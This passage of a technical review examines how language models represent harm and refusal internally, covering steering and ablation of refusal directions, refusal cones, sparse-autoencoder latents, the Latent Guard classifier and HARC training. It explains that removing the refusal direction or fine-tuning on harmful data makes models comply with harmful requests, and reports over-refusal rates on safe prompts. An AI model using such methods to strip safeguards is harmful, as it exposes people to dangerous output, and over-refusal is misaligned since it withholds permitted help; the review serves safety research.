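The refusal direction is harder to interpret. The answer about the cake is "No" with and without steering, so that example doesn't show whether the vector has any effect. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changes "Certainly" to "No", which, taken literally, means that the request could not cause harm. A vector representing harm should not have that effect.

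Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering along the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The task can't establish this, because when a vector directly promotes the word "No", the judgement could change without affecting the answer. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would avoid the overlap between refusing and answering "No".

Answering a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues call the refusal direction's effect shallow, meaning that it directly elicits refusal words. They add that without the instruction to choose between two words, the steered model can produce a mix of outputs, some declining to answer and others close to "No".

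The task therefore partly answers the misjudgement objection. The two directions had opposite effects on the same question, which would be hard to explain if both positions encoded only harm. But steering a request about a cake doesn't show whether the model misjudged the harmful prompts it accepted. Asking the inverted question about those prompts without steering would test this more directly.

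### How distinct the directions are

In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016, so these two are far apart but probably related. On its own, the angle is weak evidence that the model represents two separate concepts, since changing the pooling rule alone turned Llorente-Saguer's harm direction by 73 degrees.

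*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The paper's harm direction, also taken from the instruction token, separated harmful requests from harmless counterparts by 5 standard deviations, so a poor estimate of that direction is unlikely to explain the low cosine.

The angle also varies by layer, so a single cosine for a whole model can hide differences between layers. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the cosine in Llama 3.1 8B peaked around layer 12 and fell in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rose sharply at the last layer.

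These studies derive the harmfulness and refusal directions from prompts that are usually either harmful and refused or harmless and answered. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, separate refusal from harmfulness by comparing harmful conversations in which the model complied with harmful conversations in which it did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the resulting refusal direction was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless conversations generally became easier to separate in later turns, and using the full conversation gave a higher AUROC than using the last message alone.

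Compliance in these conversations evidently doesn't require the representation of harm to disappear. But the alignment may also be weak because the compliance direction separated its own classes less reliably, and a noisy direction tends to have a low cosine with any other direction. Husieva and Alvarez also read the compliance direction at the end-of-turn marker, the first template token in Llama 3, while Zhao and colleagues use the last template token.

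Models may represent harmfulness along several directions. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied across risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. They suggest that this could help explain why training a model to accept unsafe requests in one category sometimes makes it less safe in others, since the training may alter a refusal representation that all the categories share, but they did not test this.

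The difference in consistency could also have a simpler cause. Refusals of fraud and of violence often begin with the same words, but the requests are about different subjects. A direction fitted to one category will include that category's subject unless the harmless prompts are about the same subject.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 harm categories in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, using ten prompts per category and ten harmless Alpaca prompts. Accuracy was high across layers and categories. But each probe could succeed by detecting its category's topic, so the high accuracy doesn't establish that the models have 55 representations of harm.

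### When the last token explains the score

The last instruction token is a risky place to measure harm, because its state strongly reflects which token it is. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) fitted a harm direction at this token in billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, all given the same safety training. At layer 13, the token's identity explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the prompts' scores along this direction in 71 of the runs, and 3% to 5% in the other four.

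A likely reason is that 84% of the harmful instructions in the fitting data ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The difference in means would then include the difference between a word and a punctuation mark, much as punctuation separated AdvBench from Alpaca in the previous section.

The same problem could affect Zhao and colleagues' clusters. If the accepted harmful prompts end the same way as the refused ones, their endings alone could place them in the harmful cluster. The inversion task makes it unlikely that endings explain all of the clustering, because there is no obvious reason for a punctuation vector to change the answer about the cake to "Certainly". But the task doesn't measure how much of the clustering comes from harmfulness.

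Chang and colleagues also subtracted the average harm score for each last token. In the data recipes where the token had explained almost all the variance, the remaining scores still had an average correlation of 0.74 between models pretrained on the same data. Some shared information therefore remains, although the correlation doesn't show that it is about harm. The refusal direction at the last prompt token was less affected, with the instruction's last token explaining 19% to 57% of the variance at layer 13.

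### Latent Guard

If the hidden state at the end of the instruction represents harm even when the model complies, it should help catch requests that the model wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues used this idea to build a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a request by whether its hidden state is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster.

Latent Guard was compared with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts that language models had complied with. On persuasively phrased requests to Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 3 was 17.8% accurate. Latent Guard was competitive on the other groups of prompts, and sometimes better. It also did particularly well on harmless requests that the model had refused.

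Latent Guard caught 75% of the persuasion prompts, all of which were harmful. A classifier can raise this figure by flagging more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Latent Guard's good results on refused harmless prompts make that less of a concern, but they don't measure its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. Schwarz's matched pairs showed earlier that a probe with few false alarms on one set of safe prompts can have many on another.

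Zhao and colleagues also found that further training that made models accept harmful instructions had little effect on the representation of harmfulness that Latent Guard uses. Similarly, Llorente-Saguer found that harm remained detectable in variants altered to stop refusing.

### Where prompts fall on the harmfulness–refusal plane

A prompt's harmfulness and refusal scores can be plotted as a point on a plane. Zhao and colleagues found that prompts the models complied with generally had low refusal scores, while some groups still had high harmfulness scores. Chua and colleagues looked at this more closely in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fitted both directions to the same 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and changed only the token position between the two.

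The table gives the pattern at layer 27 of Llama. The last three groups contain prompts that obtained compliance.

| Prompt group | Harmfulness at the last instruction token | Refusal at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | High | High |
| Harmless requests | Low | Low |
| Role-play prompts | High | Low |
| Reworded requests | Below zero | High |
| Requests written as code | Low | Low |

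The role-play prompts fit Zhao and colleagues' account well, since the harmfulness signal is present but the refusal signal is weak. Neither signal appears for requests written as code, which suggests that the model doesn't represent the harm before it replies.

The reworded requests are harder to explain, because the model complied with them despite their high scores on the refusal direction. In Qwen, the role-play prompts and the reworded requests all had moderate to high scores on both directions, and the model still complied. A high refusal score at one late layer evidently isn't enough to produce a refusal. The signal may point toward refusal but be too weak, or later blocks may counteract it.

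### Signals that appear during the reply

Chua and colleagues next averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the reply. They defined a second harmfulness direction as the average for harmful replies minus the average for harmless replies, and a second refusal direction as the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies. To get the harmful replies, they suppressed the original refusal direction in the models.

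In both models, replies to the role-play and reworded prompts scored high on the new directions, close to replies to plain harmful requests. Replies to requests written as code scored moderately. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can detect harmful content while writing it even if it did not detect the harm in the prompt. On their account, the refusal signal comes too late to change a reply already under way.

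The harmfulness scores may reflect the wording and topic of the replies rather than harm. Once a reply contains harmful text, its hidden states will carry information about both, which a direction fitted to harmful and harmless replies can use to separate them. The study has no replies matched on topic to rule this out. Chua and colleagues also plotted each group at the reply token where its score peaked, which favours high scores.

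During the reply, the harmfulness and refusal directions were less distinct in Qwen than in Llama. At layer 27, their cosine was 0.69 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama. Qwen's two reply directions were more similar to each other than to the corresponding prompt directions, with which they had cosines of only about 0.3.

Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. They report that harmfulness and refusal were distinct during the reply in all five model families at the layers they selected. In the prompt, the two directions were most clearly separated in Llama and Gemma and most entangled in Mistral and Qwen. However, they also report low cosines for most of Qwen's layers, which is hard to reconcile with their description of Qwen as entangled.

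### What coupling the directions achieves

If some harmful requests obtain compliance because the representation of harm doesn't lead to refusal, training could strengthen the connection. The method that gives *HARC* its name, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, attempts this by training a small set of added weights. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the state at the last prompt token and the refusal direction. For harmful prompts, the training minimises

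$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. The loss falls as either cosine rises towards 0.5. For harmless prompts, a similar loss penalises positive cosines, and matching terms apply during the reply. The training also uses examples of refusals, plus a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless prompts.

The two terms in this formula work separately and become associated because both apply to the same harmful prompts. Despite the name, the formula doesn't require one signal to cause the other. After training, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions did rise in the trained layers and all later layers.

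GPT-4o scored how fully each reply complied with a harmful request, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the average score over three groups of prompts that often get models to comply, and the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: safe prompts refused | Qwen: harmful compliance | Qwen: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
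| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal examples and output penalty | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| With coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| With coupling in the reply | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| With coupling in both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Coupling in both the prompt and the reply cut harmful compliance by about half compared with the refusal examples and output penalty alone. It also produced the fewest refusals of safe prompts, and scores on general ability tests barely changed. Coupling in the prompt alone reduced harmful compliance as much as coupling in both places in Llama, and slightly more in Qwen. Coupling in the reply alone reduced it slightly more than coupling in both places in Llama, but less in Qwen.

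The improvement suggests that the representation of harm contained information that training could use. The ablations don't establish that this information caused the improvement, because none of them replaces the chosen directions with random ones or trains the refusal term without the harmfulness term. Pushing states towards refusal on harmful prompts might have produced much of the improvement by itself.

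Requests written as code improved least, from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. A plausible reason is that the training data included none of these test prompts, whose states resemble those of harmless requests, and training pushes harmless requests away from both directions. Chua and colleagues instead reason that these prompts give the loss almost no gradient because they start almost perpendicular to both directions. But the gradient of a cosine has length $\sin\theta/|x|$, which is greatest when the state is perpendicular to the direction.

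The method also worked in larger models, though it made them refuse harmless requests more often. Across four groups of prompts, harmful compliance fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5 72B. On CoCoNot, a second test of over-refusal, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen.

A modest amount of further training on harmful examples undid the improvement in Llama 3.1 8B about as easily as it undid ordinary refusal training. Zhao and colleagues had found that the representation of harm largely survives such training, so its connection to refusal seems more fragile, even after training designed to strengthen that connection.

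## The refusal direction: causal tests, depth and number of dimensions

In the founding paper on refusal directions, published in June 2024, Arditi and colleagues intervened on hidden states and concluded that a single direction in each model controls refusal. Later papers mostly dispute how many such directions there are and what the directions represent.

The study covers 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts to compute the difference in means at every layer and every post-instruction token, which gives 160 candidate vectors for Llama 3 8B. They kept one vector per model, chosen for its effect on refusal.

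### Making a model refuse a question about yoga

A direction is *sufficient* for refusal if adding it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. To test this, Arditi and colleagues ran the model on a harmless prompt and added the chosen vector $r$ at the layer it came from:

$$x_i' = x_i + r$$

Adding the vector at every token position moves a typical harmless state to where a typical harmful state would be. Gemma 7B normally answers the yoga request from the first section by listing the benefits. With the vector added, it replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous. The other models also refused harmless Alpaca instructions after the same kind of change.

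The strength of the effect varied between models. On the harmless validation prompts, the vector brought the average log-odds of a refusal opening to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B (equivalent to a probability of more than 99.9%) but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B (about 53%).

Any large enough disturbance might stop a model from answering, but Gemma's refusal was fluent and still about yoga, which a general breakdown wouldn't produce. The effect also depends on the vector's length. In a 2026 replication with Llama 3.1 8B, the raw difference in means made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless prompts, but a rescaled vector in the same direction made it repeat the word "prohibited" whatever the question.

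A direction is *necessary* if the model can't refuse without it. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the models' hidden states, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

The two results are strong evidence that refusal depends on this direction, but they don't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does. The ambiguity may be greatest in Llama 3, where the selected vector came from the end-of-turn marker, one token after the position where Zhao and colleagues found a separate harmfulness direction.

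Unsteered hidden states also provide some evidence. In Qwen 1.8B, states at the last position had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction for harmful prompts and a low one for harmless prompts. Adding text that got the model to comply with harmful requests lowered the similarity to about the harmless level, while adding random text of the same length left it high. The similarity therefore changed with the model's behaviour even when the request stayed the same, although this experiment used only one model and one such text.

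### Copying a state from one prompt into another

Two members of the team had looked for the source of refusal in earlier experiments, *Refusal mechanisms* (Arditi and Obeso, 2023), using *activation patching*, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. The prompts all had the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with 16 harmful objects, such as a bomb, and 16 harmless ones, such as a pie. Because only the object changed, the prompts avoided most of the differences in wording that affect comparisons between public prompt sets.

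Arditi and Obeso ran Llama 2 7B Chat on a harmful prompt about a bomb and saved its hidden states. They then ran it on a harmless prompt about a pie, replaced the state at one layer and position with the saved one, and measured the score for "Sorry" minus the score for "Sure". Two of the places where this raised the difference were unsurprising. Early-layer states at the object's position identify the object, so copying one effectively replaces the pie with a bomb. Late-layer states at the last position largely determine the first word of the reply.

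The third place was the opening bracket of the marker that ends the user's turn, in layers 5 to 15. Copying the layer-9 state there made the model refuse to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The reply mentioned a pie rather than a bomb, so the copied state evidently carried a signal to refuse without changing what the model took the request to be about.

Attention heads in layers 5 to 10 accounted for most of this signal. Copying the outputs of six heads produced a mixed reply, which offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. Doubling their contribution produced a plain refusal, so these heads are sufficient for refusal. They are not necessary for it, because Arditi and Obeso later reported that the model still refused harmful requests strongly when these heads gave no such signal.

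We would expect this result if several components could each trigger refusal. Suppose head A and head B can each do so alone. Activating either one produces a refusal, but silencing only one changes nothing, because the other still works. If refusal needed both heads, silencing either would prevent it and activating one alone would do nothing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several cases in which causal tests miss components because of redundancy, including *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate for a disabled part.

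A direction can be necessary even when no single head that writes to it is. If many heads add to the stream along the same direction, later blocks can use their combined signal without depending on any one of them. In an April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues explain that they turned from components to directions because their search for a refusal circuit had found its rough outlines but given them little insight.

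### How deep the selected layers are

The table gives the layer and token that each of the 13 selected directions came from. Layer numbers start at zero.

| Model | Selected layer | Total layers | Depth | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 21 | 80 | 26% | Last |
| Llama 3 70B | 25 | 80 | 31% | Fifth from last |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 32 | 38% | Fifth from last |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 | 32 | 44% | Last |
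| Gemma 7B | 14 | 28 | 50% | Last |
| Qwen 7B | 17 | 32 | 53% | Last |
| Gemma 2B | 10 | 18 | 56% | Second from last |
| Qwen 14B | 23 | 40 | 58% | Last |
| Yi 34B | 37 | 60 | 62% | Last |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 | 24 | 63% | Last |
| Yi 6B | 20 | 32 | 63% | Fifth from last |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 | 40 | 65% | Last |
| Qwen 72B | 62 | 80 | 78% | Last |

The median depth of the selected layers is 56%, and papers often cite this study as evidence that refusal is a middle-layer phenomenon. The selection rule partly guaranteed that result, because Arditi and colleagues excluded every candidate from the last fifth of the layers. In Qwen 72B, they selected layer 62, one below the highest layer allowed, and might have selected a later one if the rule had permitted it.

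The rule makes sense because a direction near the end of the network may simply raise the score of an opening word such as "I". Changing it would then show only that a model can't begin a refusal without the usual words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in layer 28, the last layer of Qwen3 1.7B, that the unembedding maps mainly to words that open a refusal. That direction concerns questions the model can't answer rather than harmful requests, but the same problem could arise with either.

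No rule excluded the early layers, but none of the 13 directions came from the first quarter of a network. The study is therefore better evidence that refusal directions work poorly in early layers than that they stop working in late ones.

The table also doesn't show how much better the selected layer was than the other layers. Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B belong to the same family, but their selected depths are 65% and 26%. Such a gap could arise if several layers scored almost equally well. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* instead compares layers by the difference in average projection between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. That difference peaks at layers 11 and 17.

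### Why the best layer may not be the only one that matters

Because each layer adds to the stream, the difference in means at one layer includes the difference from the layer before:

$$\delta^{(l+1)} = \delta^{(l)} + \Delta a^{(l)} + \Delta m^{(l)}$$

Here $\Delta a$ and $\Delta m$ are what the attention and MLP blocks add on average for harmful prompts, minus what they add on average for harmless prompts. A vector found at layer 12 therefore includes what earlier blocks added, so selecting that layer doesn't mean the layer itself computes the decision to refuse.

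The 2026 replication found that layer 12 had the strongest effect of any single layer in Llama 3.1 8B, but that an intervention against refusal worked about as well when it skipped that layer. Its author concludes that the model represents refusal redundantly across layers.

The equation suggests a simpler explanation. If the differences in means at layers 11, 12 and 13 are nearly the same vector, changing the stream at layers 11 and 13 also changes most of what layer 12 receives and passes on. The result shows that intervening at layer 12 is unnecessary. To show that the layer's own computation is redundant, one would have to disable its attention and MLP blocks while leaving the other layers working.

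A good layer for steering must come after the model has represented the relevant distinction, but early enough for later layers to act on the change, including the late MLP blocks that help write the refusal. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tests this idea in three multimodal models. The best layer for probing ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, while the best layer for steering always fell between 48% and 74%. The paper's formula for combining the two conditions isn't reliable yet. In one model, it put the best steering layer nine layers too early.

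Steering at too late a layer can also damage the output. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, added refusal-related directions at layers 20, 25, 28 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Layer 20 was the only one where the replies stayed coherent at every strength they tried. At layer 31, a vector 1.5 times the natural size made every output degenerate.

The best depth differs between model families even for behaviours unrelated to refusal. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested sycophancy, survival instinct and five other behaviours. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The refusal directions show a similar pattern, with all four Qwen models above 50% and both Llama 3 models below 40%. So part of the variation in the table may come from differences between the families' layers that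 aren't specific to refusal.

Probing can still help narrow the choice of layer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), steering at the layer with the clearest class separation gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, and trying the top three layers raised this to 97%. Defaulting to the middle layer is riskier. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), steering at the middle layer had no effect on completions in Gemma 2 2B or OLMo 2 1B, but steering at a different layer chosen with the logit lens worked in both.

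In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with probe weights at a single layer changed the states there, but the effect disappeared a few layers later. When the steering covered a range of layers, the effect lasted through to the output. Steering with a refusal direction at one layer is often enough to change the output, which suggests that later layers don't cancel it as readily. But the comparison is loose, because *Stories in Space* steered a different concept and used probe weights instead of a difference in means.

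### Cones of refusal directions

Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradient descent, rather than averages, to find vectors that control refusal while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

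They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has this effect. A *concept cone* of dimension $N$ has perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ of length 1 and contains every vector

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \cdots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

except zero. The weights can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would be expected to reduce refusal. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between $b_1$ and $b_2$.

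Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They sampled vectors from inside each cone to check that the basis vectors weren't the only ones that worked. As the cone's dimension rose, more of the sampled vectors had weak effects, and this happened at lower dimensions in small Qwen2.5 models than in large ones. The researchers suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more refusal directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

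A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five mechanisms. Suppose that later blocks respond to only one direction, $g$, and choose five perpendicular vectors placed evenly around it, so that

$$g = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 + b_5}{\sqrt{5}}$$

Each $b_i$ then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with $g$, and every other direction in the cone has a higher cosine. Adding a long enough vector along any of these directions will therefore induce refusal, even though refusal depends only on the component along $g$.

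Tests of necessity are harder to explain this way, because removing any one of the five vectors from a state pointing along $g$ would still leave 80% of its component in that direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions throughout the cones could pass such tests too, which is better evidence that refusal involves more than one dimension. But changing an early layer also indirectly affects later ones, so the number of perpendicular vectors still doesn't give the number of mechanisms.

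### Why perpendicular directions can affect each other

If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, adding $v$ to a state leaves its projection on $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot (x + \alpha v) = r \cdot x$$

This holds only until the next block, where an MLP may read the component along $v$ and write something along $r$. Steering with $v$ would then change the projection on $r$. Perpendicular directions are therefore not necessarily independent, because independence also depends on what the network computes from them.

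Wollschläger and colleagues observed such an interaction between the difference-in-means direction and a refusal direction perpendicular to it. Intervening on either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if intervening on either one doesn't change the cosine between the hidden states and the other at any layer considered. They added a penalty for such changes to their search and found several directions that nearly met the criterion and still affected refusal more than random vectors did. Each new direction also had to be independent of all the earlier ones, and later directions had weaker effects.

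In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several of these directions together affected refusal more than intervening on one. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers did not increase the effect, as we would expect if those vectors were versions of the same signal. This comparison supports the claim that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues go further and describe the directions as distinct mechanisms. But two directions could leave each other's cosines unchanged and still feed the same late block, which produces "I cannot" in response to either. The team also trained every direction on the same target replies, some of which they had produced by steering with the difference in means. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

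### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some involve safety or content policy, such as hate speech, while others involve requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks or treat the model as a human being. One set covers over-refusal. For each kind, they took the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts of that kind and 32 benign ones.

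In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of the resulting directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

Ten of the directions start from the average of the same benign prompts, so a cosine of 0.5 between two of them doesn't establish that they share a refusal component. If the average states for hate speech, incomplete requests and benign prompts were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign average to the other two would then meet at 60 degrees, with a cosine of exactly 0.5, even though hate speech and incomplete requests would be no more like each other than either is like the benign prompts.

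The steering results are more informative. The team tested every direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly 50% of each group. For seven of the directions, the table gives the percentage of harmful and benign prompts that each model refused after steering.

| Direction taken from | Gemma: harmful / benign | Llama: harmful / benign | Qwen: harmful / benign |
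|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Over-refusal | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Requests with no determinate answer | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

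Most directions made the models refuse nearly everything. Any direction that increased refusal of harmful prompts also increased over-refusal about as much. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single control knob, and the table largely supports that description. The direction for incomplete requests is an exception, since it had no clear effect in Qwen at the strength reported.

The comparison also hides differences between directions, because several of the strengths produce nearly the maximum effect. Two directions that both make a model refuse 100% of prompts may differ considerably in their effects at half the strength. Joad and colleagues tested lower strengths too, and report that the directions unrelated to safety approached the maximum effect more gradually but followed the same trade-off.

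Their necessity tests suggest that refusal has more than one component. Intervening on the general safety direction broadly suppressed safety refusals, but the models still declined many requests that were incomplete, impossible or treated the model as a human. Apparently, a direction can be enough to trigger every kind of refusal without being necessary for all of them.

### The same decision in different words

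The 11 directions differed more in how they made the model refuse than in whether they made it refuse. Directions from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, while safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

Khindkar and Povarova measured this effect on prompts that Gemma 2 9B already refuses, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. They added the difference in mean activations between harmful and neutral prompts, at twice its natural size. Words about danger, harm or illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size gave at most 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the requests.

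The reverse change was weaker. For harmful prompts, adding a direction taken from system-prompt requests raised the rate of phrases such as "language model" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harmful-prompt direction carries information about the vocabulary of refusal. The direction may instead make the request seem harmful to the model, which then words its refusal accordingly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used only ten prompts at each strength, though all ten shifted towards the vocabulary of harm.

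### What sparse autoencoders add

Joad and colleagues explain the common effect of their directions with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second neural network that takes a hidden state $x$, turns it into a longer list of numbers $z$, and reconstructs the state from that list:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction but keeps most entries of $z$ at zero for any given input. Each entry, or *latent*, has its own direction in the residual stream, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active ones. The aim is for each latent to capture a distinct and understandable pattern (*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, 2025). The autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used at layer 20 of Gemma has about 16,000 latents, of which around 91 are active at a time.

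For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues looked for latents that were active much more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and averaged the directions of the top ten. Steering Gemma with this average again raised both refusal and over-refusal, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects. The refusal latents also closely reproduced the original directions, with cosines mostly between 0.85 and 0.97.

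A few latents appeared across the different kinds of refusal, and a larger number appeared in only one or a few kinds. These specialised latents matched particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers or brief replies in which the model said it didn't understand. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of common latents, which make the model refuse, and specialised latents, which affect the wording.

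The explanation fits the steering results, but the evidence for it is less consistent in Llama. Steering with the latents for assistance with crimes raised refusal of benign prompts from 50% to 98%, while refusal of harmful prompts rose only to 59%. The raw directions produced a different trade-off.

It is also unclear what the common core represents. The latents came from the token just before the reply, where the model may already be computing its opening words. Joad and colleagues used a language model to label the latents, and it labelled several as relating to harm in one dataset and to missing abilities in another. These latents may represent a general readiness to decline, but the labels may just reflect the examples the labelling model was given.

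### Variation in the states and control over the reply

Some papers count dimensions by measuring how hidden states vary. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that explaining 80% of this variation took more principal components for wrongly refused prompts than for refused harmful ones. The direction from answered harmless prompts to wrongly refused ones also differed between tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis. At layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful refusals.

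The changing directions suggest that one vector won't correct over-refusal on every task. The number of components is weaker evidence, because hidden states also vary with the task and the text to be processed. They could vary along hundreds of dimensions even if refusal depends on only one.

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that refusal is nonlinear. They reduced the hidden states of six small models from the Llama, Qwen and BLOOM families to a few dimensions, using PCA, t-SNE and the related method UMAP. They scored the separation between harmful and harmless prompts on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. Each model's best score was between −0.40 and −0.51 with PCA, and between −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP.

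UMAP and t-SNE can improve this score just by drawing neighbouring points together, so the gap doesn't show that the underlying distinction is nonlinear. The layer with the best score depended on the method. For Qwen2 1.5B, it was layer 4 with PCA, layer 2 with t-SNE and layer 18 with UMAP.

Hildebrandt and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, not refusals with answers, and they didn't intervene on the states. Their pictures support the narrower conclusion that harmful prompts can form subgroups and that model families arrange the two classes differently. A single direction could still control refusal across all those subgroups.

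### Repeated opening words in refusal training

The way developers train refusals may help to explain why one direction does so much. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo 2 1B. Suppose that every refusal in the training data begins with the same token $t$. For each harmful prompt, training on that first token pushes the final hidden state in the direction

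$$w_t - \sum_k p_k\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the unembedding vector for token $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives it. The term $w_t$ is the same for a request about fraud and a request about weapons. Training therefore tends to push both in a similar direction.

To measure how concentrated such changes are, Labunets uses the *stable rank* of a matrix with one row per prompt. It equals 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and $k$ if they spread equally over $k$ perpendicular directions. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is

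$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. It is 1 when all refusals begin with "I" and 4 when four openings are equally common.

In Labunets's experiments, when the openings were more varied, the hidden states generally had higher stable ranks and refusal depended less on a single direction. The updates from first-token training also matched the model's actual refusal direction, but only partly, and the study covers one small model, so other causes may contribute.

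Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers to avoid directions that merely promote an opening word. But training on the first token changes earlier layers too, and Labunets found that the effect of varied openings extended back through the late layers. A refusal direction from the middle of the network may therefore still partly reflect the words with which the model learned to refuse.

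## Which parts of the network recognise harm and which write the refusal

A refusal direction found at layer 12 may come from any of the earlier blocks. To find out which, researchers examine the updates that individual attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream. Weng and colleagues did this in October 2026 for 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They conclude that attention blocks supply most of the information about harm and that MLP blocks, especially late ones, turn it into a refusal.

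### Four measures of what a block adds

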